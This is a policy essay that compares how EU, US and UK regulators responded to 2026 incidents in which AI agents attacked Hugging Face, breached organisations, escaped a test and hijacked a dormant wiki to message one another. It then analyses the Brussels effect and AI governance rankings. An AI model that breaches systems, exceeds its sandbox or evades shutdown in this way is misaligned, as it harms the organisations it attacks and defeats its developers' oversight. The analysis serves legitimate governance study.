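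AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring, and Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. On 23 September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

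### Who had a right to know?

Of the three, only the EU had a law that arguably required developers to report these incidents to a regulator. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, and the Commission published a reporting template that November. The Commission also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This removes one reason for a developer to stay silent.

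Whether the duty covered these incidents is less clear. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, the deadline was 25 July, eight days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines for missing it. OpenAI could also argue that no deadline applied, because it says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. But ITPro reports that a combination of models carried out the attack, and the argument would be much weaker for any model OpenAI was already selling.

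The Commission has not described the law's reach consistently. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it said the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier was more cautious in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Under the first reading, a developer might have to report a dangerous incident that never left its laboratory, while under the second it could wait until the incident affected Europe.

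Four members of the European Parliament think the rules do not cover testing at all. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Their reading may be wrong, but lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic can still use it.

OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. In May its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. OpenAI did file one about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

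The wiki also exposed a gap in the Code. Agents wrote about 18,000 posts on it over two months and used it to message one another, but they stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm, so a harmless incident has no obvious deadline, even if it shows that a developer has lost track of its agents. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI conceded that the industry lacked "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend. A reporting duty also helps little when the developer does not notice the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki posts before either OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office did.

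No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told the magazine that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". His account fits the definition of an incident shared by California, New York and Illinois, which is so narrow that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack could go unreported.

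Britain had no reporting duty for frontier developers either. Its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has powers over personal data. It said in August that it was "monitoring developments closely" and regularly spoke to OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro's *Reports* describes this as looking into the two companies, but the regulator did not announce an investigation. A month earlier, the regulator had promoted a scheme to give innovators temporary exemptions from parts of data protection law.

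### What did the governments do?

The Commission's information requests of late August were only partly about the incidents. Only the set sent to some developers of the most advanced models dealt with safety, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Constantin reports that one of the security questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

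OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to KultureGeek, the Commission sent each company two requests, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies and how the developer had changed its risk assessments since. The Commission's power to require an answer was the clearest advantage the European system showed in this episode, since British officials could only have asked again.

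The Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents, according to its page on the panel. By December it had not announced an evaluation of any model, and its power to take products off the market was poorly suited to models that had never been on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could simply say it had shut down the offending model and was using a different one. He suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. That remedy would address what went wrong more directly, but the Commission would first have to win the argument that the Act covers testing.

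Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took a more diplomatic approach, saying on 16 September that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier". The phrase came from an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, published four days earlier, that called for slower development. Companies could decline the invitation, since the AI Act has no provision for slowing the industry as a whole. The invitation was also slightly awkward for the Commission, whose spokesperson said the same week that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

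Europe could not count on access to the models. Washington had restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss new safeguards on 4 August, aiming to persuade them to submit their models to voluntary security tests. The tests came from Donald Trump's order of 2 June, so the incidents at most made a meeting about an existing plan more urgent.

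Some members of Congress wanted to go further. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models (OECD, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate inquiry can make a company's failures public and build support for a law, but the Senate cannot use one to fine the company.

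The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more power over companies. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to that disclosure. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a coordinated slowdown less likely. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the laboratories could agree safety standards, and Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for regulation. His concern is reasonable, because rules that the leading companies negotiate among themselves can easily keep out smaller rivals. Without an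 exemption, though, any company that slows down has to do so alone and risks falling behind its competitors.

In June, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline over a jailbreak with no known victims, but it took no comparable public action against OpenAI after the company's agents attacked another firm. Export controls would have been little use against OpenAI, since it had not given the model to anyone. The White House settled for the voluntary accord of 29 September.

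In a separate response, California Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September ordered an expert group to recommend within two months how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and to advance work on a "kill switch" for frontier models. Widening the definition of a reportable incident would be easier, and it would close the gap that Johnston identified.

Britain's first response, in August, was Kanishka Narayan's conditional promise to consider legislation. He told Reuters that this could include compulsory testing before deployment, but that he did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 12 October he announced a package of measures in a speech at Imperial College London:

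- Three ministers would lead urgent work to find weaknesses in government systems with frontier AI.
- AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department responsible for digital policy would work out how to contain incidents involving agents.
- The government would look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses.

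Most of this would make Britain harder to attack, whether the attack comes from a criminal or from an American company's experiment. The government has made some progress. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a central monitoring service has cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, and that government hackathons using frontier AI found more than 400 software flaws.

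The part that might have affected developers was much vaguer. Tech.eu described the government as "exploring" changes to the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the package contained no duty on developers, no new regulatory power and no timetable, and that the reporting rule might apply only to operators of essential services. A hospital would then have to tell the government that an agent had broken into its systems, but the company running the agent would not. The hospital might not know about the break-in, since the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. Polo's criticism still held in December, because the bill Andy Burnham promised on 30 November would also place no safety duties on frontier developers.

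In the same speech, Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This advice would not have stopped the agent that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI says it never released the main model. The government also cannot say that every developer opposes regulation, because OpenAI has suggested that Britain replace its sector-by-sector approach with AI-specific rules and give AISI a central role, according to Mondaq.

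### What did the companies do themselves?

The companies took the steps that most directly limited what their models could do. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported a broader halt at OpenAI in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

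| Date in 2026 | What the company announced | Government action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks | EU enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the White House meeting was on 4 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | The Commission sent its first requests in late August |
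| By 25 September | OpenAI would pause most other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could use tools | Von der Leyen announced her invitation on 16 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed internal safety tests | The White House meeting and accord followed on 29 September |

None of these announcements followed a known government order. In the last case the company seems to have influenced the government, since Fladgate says the cancellation prompted Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to call the meeting. Government pressure could still have played a part in the earlier pauses. OpenAI knew that the EU had just gained the power to fine it, and Anthropic had lost two models because of an official letter in June. But both also had commercial reasons to stop, because few businesses will buy an agent that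 its maker cannot contain, and we can't tell from the dates how much each motive mattered.

Some results are easier to attribute to governments. The Commission obtained written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing them in early December, Bloomberg reported. The White House obtained dated promises of internal controls, but nobody can enforce them. Britain regained early access to models for AISI, which was working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October. The AI Act probably also prompted OpenAI's report on the wiki, since it is the obvious reason to file such a document in Brussels.

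Companies can start and end pauses as they choose. OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's models, but Fladgate reports that it would cover only models already on sale. It would not have covered the internal research model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face attack.

The proposed kill switches also face a practical problem. On 20 September, an automated shutdown failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A law could let officials order a shutdown within minutes, but the order would still depend on the developer having a working switch.

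### Which system makes people safer?

The incidents provide little evidence about whether stricter rules reduced the danger, because the three regulatory systems applied to the same companies at the same time. OpenAI did not run one set of agents under European law and another under British law. Europeans and Americans were exposed to the same experiments, so there is no comparison group.

The timing makes the comparison even less fair to the EU. The attacks on Hugging Face and the wiki, the Claude breaches and the Medicare intrusion all happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties with fines. The duties did not prevent these incidents, but this does not show whether they would have worked with fines behind them. If there are fewer incidents next year, the cause could be the Commission's powers, better containment at the companies, or luck.

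A count of incidents would also be a poor measure, because it depends on how hard people look. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. A country that required reports of all of them would seem to have a far worse record than one that required none. The known incidents did fairly little damage, so they did not test how any of the three governments would handle an agent that shut down a hospital or a power grid.

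Better evidence would come from comparing developers that face different duties over several years. The American state laws may eventually allow this, since their heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If companies just above that threshold had fewer serious incidents than similar companies just below it, the duties would be a plausible reason, provided someone counted incidents the same way for both groups. So few companies train frontier models that this comparison might take many years.

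## Whose rules have others copied?

Copying is easier to observe than effects on safety, because anyone can compare laws and company policies. But the comparison shows only which rules are similar, not where they came from. On frontier safety, much of what looks like European influence seems to have come from the United States or from the companies themselves.

### The Brussels and California effects

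The EU has often changed how companies behave outside its borders without negotiating a treaty. The law professor Anu Bradford named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) distinguished two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules to their worldwide business because one version of a product costs less than several. In the de jure form, other governments write the rules into their own law. The de facto form often leads to the de jure form, because companies that have already paid to comply have a reason to lobby at home for the same rules, so that their domestic rivals have to pay too.

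The best-known digital example is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025), Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards for their global business, and the law inspired data laws in California and Brazil.

Bradford built on the "California effect", an older idea from the political scientist David Vogel. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules. Companies that want to sell there must meet its standards, and they often find it cheapest to make all their products that way, so California sometimes sets the standard for the other states.

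The lobbying step probably matters less for frontier AI than it did for chemicals or food. It depends on companies that sell in Europe facing domestic rivals that don't. American frontier developers compete mainly with one another, and nearly all of them already have to follow European law.

### Would developers apply EU rules worldwide?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, break the de facto effect into two choices by the company. It has to stay in the European market, and then it has to prefer one compliant product to two different ones. In symbols, EU rules spread through companies when

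$$R > K \quad \text{and} \quad D > G$$

where $R$ is the profit from European sales, $K$ is the cost of complying in Europe, $D$ is the extra cost of keeping a separate European version, and $G$ is what the company would lose by complying everywhere else as well.

Bradford's five conditions fit into this scheme. Market size, regulatory capacity and inelastic targets keep companies in the market and make them comply. Non-divisibility makes $D$ large. Strict standards are necessary because a rule weaker than everyone else's adds no requirement that companies could apply abroad.

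| Condition | Meaning | Does the EU meet it for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies would lose too much by leaving | Probably |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules | In law, but with few staff and no fines yet |
| Strict standards | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | On most points |
| Inelastic targets | What the regulator controls cannot move away | Mostly |
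| Non-divisibility | Companies cannot easily treat markets differently | For some duties only |

A market's influence on a company depends on how much of the company's business it accounts for. An EU directive on recycling old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did. American AI developers look more like the Korean and Japanese carmakers. Most of the leading ones signed the Code of Practice, which they would be unlikely to do if they planned to leave the EU market.

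The EU's rules are not the strictest on every point, since California makes large developers publish more and New York gives them less time to report most incidents. Bradford foresaw this situation. A company that cannot separate its markets may follow the strictest part of each law and end up with a standard that is tougher than any one government asked for and that no government could claim as its own.

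By "inelastic targets" Bradford means mainly consumers, who, unlike capital, do not move when rules tighten. European users of AI models will not move abroad to get a newer one, but suppliers can still leave. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI company, withdrew from the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk. This is weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, because the company also left Britain, which has no such law.

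Scholars disagree most about the non-divisibility condition. Crum argues that AI does not meet it, because providers can easily tailor applications to different countries and customers can replace one model with another. He also expects the AI market to fragment, unlike the market for internet platforms. That prediction seems right for applications but less so for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

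The answer also depends on the duty. A developer that tests a model for help with biological weapons learns the result for every market at once, and it cannot protect a model's weights for Europe alone, because a stolen copy works anywhere. For these duties $G$ is close to zero. But a developer can launch a model in America and delay its European release by a few weeks while losing little. So the Brussels effect should be strongest for testing and security and weakest for release decisions.

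Developers test and secure their models worldwide, as this reasoning predicts. But several did so before the AI Act's duties began, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish frameworks covering testing and security. EU law is therefore no longer the only possible reason for what they do outside Europe.

### What the 2022 forecast got right

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. Their test was easier to meet than Bradford's because they counted any spread of rules from the EU, whether or not market forces caused it.

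| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply the rules for some high-risk products worldwide | Too early to test, because the EU has postponed the main duties |
| Developers of foundation models may do the same | Practices are similar worldwide, but many came before the duties |
| The American federal government is unlikely to copy the Act | Correct so far |
| American states, notably California, may copy parts of EU regulation | California has a frontier law, but with an American threshold |
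| China is more likely than the United States to copy the Act | Unclear, since China had already written some AI rules of its own |
| A "Washington effect" is unlikely | Correct for statutes, but Biden's compute threshold has spread |

The most confident prediction in the forecast was that companies making high-risk products, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, would also follow duties like risk management and record-keeping in other markets. The European Commission had estimated that the high-risk rules would add at most 6 to 10% to the cost of developing such systems. The main duties will not start until December 2027, so no company has yet had to bear that cost in full, and the prediction remains untested.

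Siegmann and Anderljung's guess about general-purpose models was more cautious. The Commission's draft had no special duties for such models, but they noted that lawmakers might add some, as lawmakers later did. Their remark also shows that these duties were under discussion in Brussels more than a year before Biden's order, although the compute threshold came later.

The forecast was too hopeful about cooperation between the United States and the EU, which have since spent much of their energy on AI rules opposing each other. At the time, they were coordinating technology policy through a joint council, and together they accounted for more than half of the world's spending on AI. The forecast suggested that they could promote common rules very effectively if they agreed.

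They also suggested in passing that Californian AI rules might shape federal ones, as a new California effect, and this has held up better than their main claim. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. Its frontier provisions use the same main elements as the state laws, according to CSIS. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, so if Congress passed it, California's approach would spread but the state would lose the power to change it.

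### Four measures in nine documents

The fullest comparison of frontier rules comes from CSIS, which set nine documents side by side: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four measures kept recurring:

- a safety framework that sets out risks, safeguards and security measures
- publication of that framework, often with parts removed
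- an assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities
- steps to reduce the risks that the assessment finds

The nine documents are weaker evidence of agreement than nine independent decisions would be. One Californian senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two of the bills. Companies probably helped to shape the Seoul text before they signed it, and Anthropic wrote its proposal alone.

CSIS doubts that the likeness is a Brussels effect. It points out that Biden's order was the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI and became a benchmark for the Europeans then negotiating their own rules. After that, many of the same people worked on several texts. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, began leading a group that drafted the European Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another drafting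 group and co-wrote the report on frontier policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Many campaign groups and companies also lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. One of the two people who wrote the CSIS analysis now advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has no obvious motive to play down European influence.

SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that American states took their ambition from the EU. CSIS reports that European legislators never considered anything like the bill's shutdown requirement or its duties on suppliers of computing power, and that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

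The later American laws contain neither of those provisions. They stayed close to what leading companies already did, with Illinois's audits as the main exception. This suggests that company practice was a common source for the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, other companies were asked to write them under the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in 2025 the Code and SB 53 made the practice something regulators could check.

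CSIS also cites a 2025 Oxford study that found much overlap between companies' frameworks and the European Code. The overlap alone does not show whether the companies followed the Code or its drafters followed the companies. A single document written to satisfy both EU and Californian rules would be more informative, especially if the developer applied a purely European requirement, such as assessing threats to fundamental rights, to models it did not sell in Europe.

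### From likeness to influence

Gilardi (2016) separates convergence, in which policies become more alike, from diffusion, in which one government's policy affects another's. Convergence can happen without diffusion if governments respond separately to the same problem. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that this is hard to rule out for AI.

Researchers usually look for four mechanisms of diffusion. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) defines three of them. Governments learn when they respond to the success or failure of a policy elsewhere. They compete when they adjust to rivals for the same resources, such as investment. They emulate when they adopt what seems appropriate, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. The fourth is coercion, in which a powerful government or institution uses threats or conditional rewards.

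Governments have had little chance to learn from each other's frontier rules, because the laws are too new to have results. Emulation is a better explanation. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes a theory in which communities of experts and international organisations define what good policy looks like, and the experts who worked on both the Code and Californian policy are a fair example. But the effect of emulation may not last. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found signs of all four mechanisms in the antismoking policies of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, and the effect of imitating larger cities faded sooner than the others.

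That study had hundreds of cities and 25 years of decisions to work with. Only a handful of jurisdictions have binding duties for frontier developers, and all of those duties are less than two years old. Statistics cannot separate the mechanisms here, so the evidence has to come from the history of each law. Four kinds would help:

- drafts that change after another government acts
- official papers or speeches that name a foreign law as the model
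- wording or numbers too specific for two drafters to choose by chance
- dates that rule out copying in the other direction

New York's copying of California meets most of these tests. An early version of the RAISE Act used training cost to decide which models to cover, and had a separate rule for models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. After California enacted SB 53, New York dropped both and adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe also fell from 100 to 50 in SB 53's final text, and then in the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts. CSIS describes this as a "lock-in effect". It is the clearest case of copying in frontier safety law, and it differs from Vogel's effect because legislators copied the rules directly instead of waiting for companies to spread them.

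The American laws have no such clear link to the AI Act. They leave out the features that would identify a European source, such as the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and the coverage of societal risks like large-scale manipulation. A draft of SB 53 did contain something like the Commission's power to add smaller models. It would have let the attorney general propose covering them, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final law does not include this power.

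European influence could still have reached California through the people who worked on both texts, without leaving distinctive wording. The published texts cannot show whether this happened, but interviews with the drafters might.

### South Korea's mixture

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as a comprehensive AI statute combined with policies to develop the industry. Its structure looks partly European because it covers AI across the economy and puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does for high-risk ones.

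South Korea's safety duties for the most powerful systems start at $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as Biden's and California's and ten times the EU's, so South Korea did not simply copy the EU. Its officials most likely drew on both the American and EU rules, which they knew well from co-hosting the Seoul summit.

Korea may not have chosen its threshold to follow Washington. A government that hopes to build up its own AI companies has a good reason to prefer the higher of two available thresholds, because fewer of those companies will reach it. Korean drafting papers might show which consideration mattered more. For now, the Korean law is better evidence of a Brussels effect on AI regulation in general than on frontier safety.

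### Institutes after Britain's

Britain has no frontier AI law for others to copy, so the "London Effect" that Caputo and colleagues hoped for in 2024 has not been possible. If any governments have followed Britain, they are the ones that have set up institutes like AISI. An opinion article for CEPA, by a fellow whom Google sponsors, lists the founding members of an international network of safety institutes that began in 2024 as Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes of their own.

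The dates are consistent with British influence on most of the network's members. The American case is less clear, because the United States announced its institute at the Bletchley summit, while Britain was launching AISI. It may have been responding to British plans, but it was too early to learn from British results. It is also doubtful that the EU followed Britain, since its representative in the network is the AI Office, a regulator with powers that AISI lacks.

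A shared name is also weak evidence that an institute does the same work as AISI. In CEPA's article, Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. A government could open an institute with none of these. The American institute has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

AISI's methods may be the most useful thing it offers other governments. It publishes evaluations and tools on an open platform called Inspect, so other governments can run the same kind of test without designing their own. The number of governments that use Inspect to inform their own decisions would be a better measure of British influence than the number of institutes. Even those governments would be copying only a British way of gathering evidence, and would have to look elsewhere for rules to apply to that evidence.

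### Pressure for lighter rules

Coercion and competition can spread weak rules as easily as strict ones. Velliet (2026), writing for the French research institute Ifri, describes a campaign by Donald Trump's administration to deregulate technology on both sides of the Atlantic. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. It also reports that in April 2026 another official, Jacob Helberg, blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in transatlantic cooperation on AI.

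The effect of this pressure is harder to establish. According to the same article, some of the push came from member states and from within the Commission. Late technical standards were also a problem, and Helberg was complaining about a competition law rather than the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus left the duties for frontier developers intact, so if American pressure did help to delay the AI Act, it delayed the high-risk rules, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread.

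Delay also weakens the EU's example because a government deciding whether to copy the high-risk rules can see that the EU found them too difficult to apply on time. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* reports that the Commission also proposed making it easier for AI developers to use personal data, which would loosen the privacy rules that largely earned the EU its reputation as a digital regulator.

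The AI Act is harder to copy than the GDPR. Crum points out that it leaves many standards to be set later and combines two different systems, one for uses and one for general-purpose models. Other countries also had a practical reason to match European privacy law, which was to keep data flowing to and from Europe, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward to a government that adopts similar duties for frontier developers. Crum expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another and the EU to revise its rules as it learns, though he wrote in 2025 that it was too early to test this.

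Some governments have looked at the European model and chosen something lighter. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in 2025, a year after the EU adopted its AI Act. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the Japanese law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. Singapore also uses non-binding tools, including guidance on AI agents that it issued in January 2026.

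Despite these choices, the American approach is not the world's norm. University of Southampton's *Trump’s EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the ‘Brussels Effect’* objects that Bradford takes nearly all her examples from the United States. It argues that the United States is the outlier in preferring light regulation, especially of technology platforms. On that view, a country with rules like the EU's may want similar things rather than be copying Brussels. The objection reduces the credit due to Brussels, but it also suggests that strict AI rules could spread further without being copied.

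## What do published rankings measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Several organisations rank countries on AI policy. In 2026, Britain was in the top tier of one ranking, the United States came first in another, and EU members took five of the top six places in a third. These rankings are composite indices, which combine many weighted indicators into one score. They disagree largely because they measure different things, and rules for frontier developers are a small part of each.

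### What the indices count

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135 countries. Its publisher, a South African think tank called the Global Center on AI Governance, hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, its announcement of the second edition. The indicators fall under five headings: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and trust and safety. Frontier safety fits only under the last. The publisher also objects that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harms to people, such as misinformation and violence. A government that concentrated on the most capable models would therefore miss most of what the index rewards.

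The AI and Democratic Values Index places 90 countries in five tiers. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) lists its 12 metrics. Seven measure whether a country has endorsed or carried out an international text, such as the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The other five cover matters such as public participation and an independent AI agency. None of the 12 mentions model testing, incident reports or duties on developers. Rotenberg founded the group that publishes the index. He helped to draft the OECD principles, and his group helped to draft the treaty, so the index partly measures how far governments agree with its publisher.

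Three other indices mostly measure the ability to build or use AI. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses whether 195 governments can use AI for public benefit. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that it covers government capacity, the technology sector and data infrastructure. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares more than 30 countries under eight headings, of which only two, responsible AI and policy, bear on regulation. The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation) is more relevant to regulation. It covers 40 countries under four headings: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and how well governance works. It also tracks AI incidents. But a strong AI industry still raises a country's score under the first heading.

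Researchers at Fudan University presented the newest of the six rankings in Shanghai in July 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026) gives equal weight to four dimensions: capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The full Chinese report, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), lists all 37 indicators, which include supercomputers, academic papers, renewable power and digital aid to poorer countries. The three that come closest to safety are grouped under trustworthiness and make up an eighth of the total score. They are the number of AI incidents, the development of governance tools, and how mature a government's own AI governance is. A country also scores higher for having produced more frontier models.

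| Index | Countries | What it mainly counts | What bears on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 | Policies on AI and rights, and evidence that governments carry them out | Part of one heading out of five |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | 90 | Support for international principles, participation, transparency | None of the 12 metrics directly |
| AGILE Index | 40 | AI development and governance | Instruments and incidents, for AI in general |
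| Government AI Readiness Index | 195 | Governments' ability to use AI | Very little |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | More than 30 | Research, investment, skills and infrastructure | Parts of two headings out of eight |
| Shanghai index | 40 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability | Three of 37 indicators, for AI in general |

Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a policy chapter that covers national strategies, legislative records, congressional hearings and public spending. Counts of laws show how active legislatures are, but they give a law on AI-generated images the same weight as one on frontier developers.

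### Three indices, three winners

The two rights-based indices and the one from Shanghai give very different pictures:

| Index | Britain | United States | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition | 7th | 53.3 out of 100, outside the top 15 | Italy 2nd, Ireland 3rd, France 4th, Netherlands 5th, Germany 6th |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2026 | Tier I | Tier III | Netherlands in Tier I, France and Germany in Tier II |
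| Shanghai index, 2026 | 52.1 out of 100 | 77.5, first | France 57.6, Germany 49.2 |

All three score individual EU member states but not the EU itself, which is a serious limitation here because the EU regulates frontier developers centrally.

Comparing EU members' scores helps show what the indices measure. Members share the same frontier law, so they would score about the same if frontier rules were a large part of the score. Yet in the Global Index on Responsible AI, Italy scores 72.7 and Bulgaria scores no more than 61.9, the score of Chile, which ranks just above it. In the Shanghai index, France is more than eight points ahead of Germany. Differences this large must come from something other than frontier rules. Norway ranks first in the Global Index on Responsible AI but has no frontier developer to regulate.

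Britain's place in Tier I is not based on a frontier law either. Rotenberg lists its strengths as its AI safety institute, its role in hosting the summit and its signature on the Council of Europe treaty. The United States also signed the treaty under Joe Biden, but Donald Trump's administration has since stopped engaging with it. In May 2026, Rotenberg was still asking whether enough countries would ratify it for it to take effect.

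South Korea's ranking is another reason to doubt that this index rewards binding law. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) named the country among its five leaders. A year later, after South Korea's AI Basic Act had taken effect, it was not among the six countries in Tier I, so something else must have outweighed the new law.

The United States has fallen in both rights-based indices. It came fifth, one place behind Britain, in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI (Global Center on AI Governance, *AI Governance Fails to Deliver*, 2024). The change of president is the obvious explanation for the fall, but part of it may come from the method, because the second edition distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out. Its evidence ends in September 2025, so it covers parts of two presidencies and misses Trump's orders of 2026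 and the Commission's enforcement powers. State laws may have kept the country from falling further. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that they supported its middling place in an annual index of democratic AI policy.

The United States ranks first in the Shanghai index mainly because of its industry. The country scores 95.9 for capability, and without that dimension its average would fall from 77.5 to about 71.4. Even this lower figure depends heavily on size, because the other dimensions include total AI investment, patents and renewable power. On responsibility, the dimension closest to regulation, France leads with 79.7, while China scores 78.0 and the United States 77.2.

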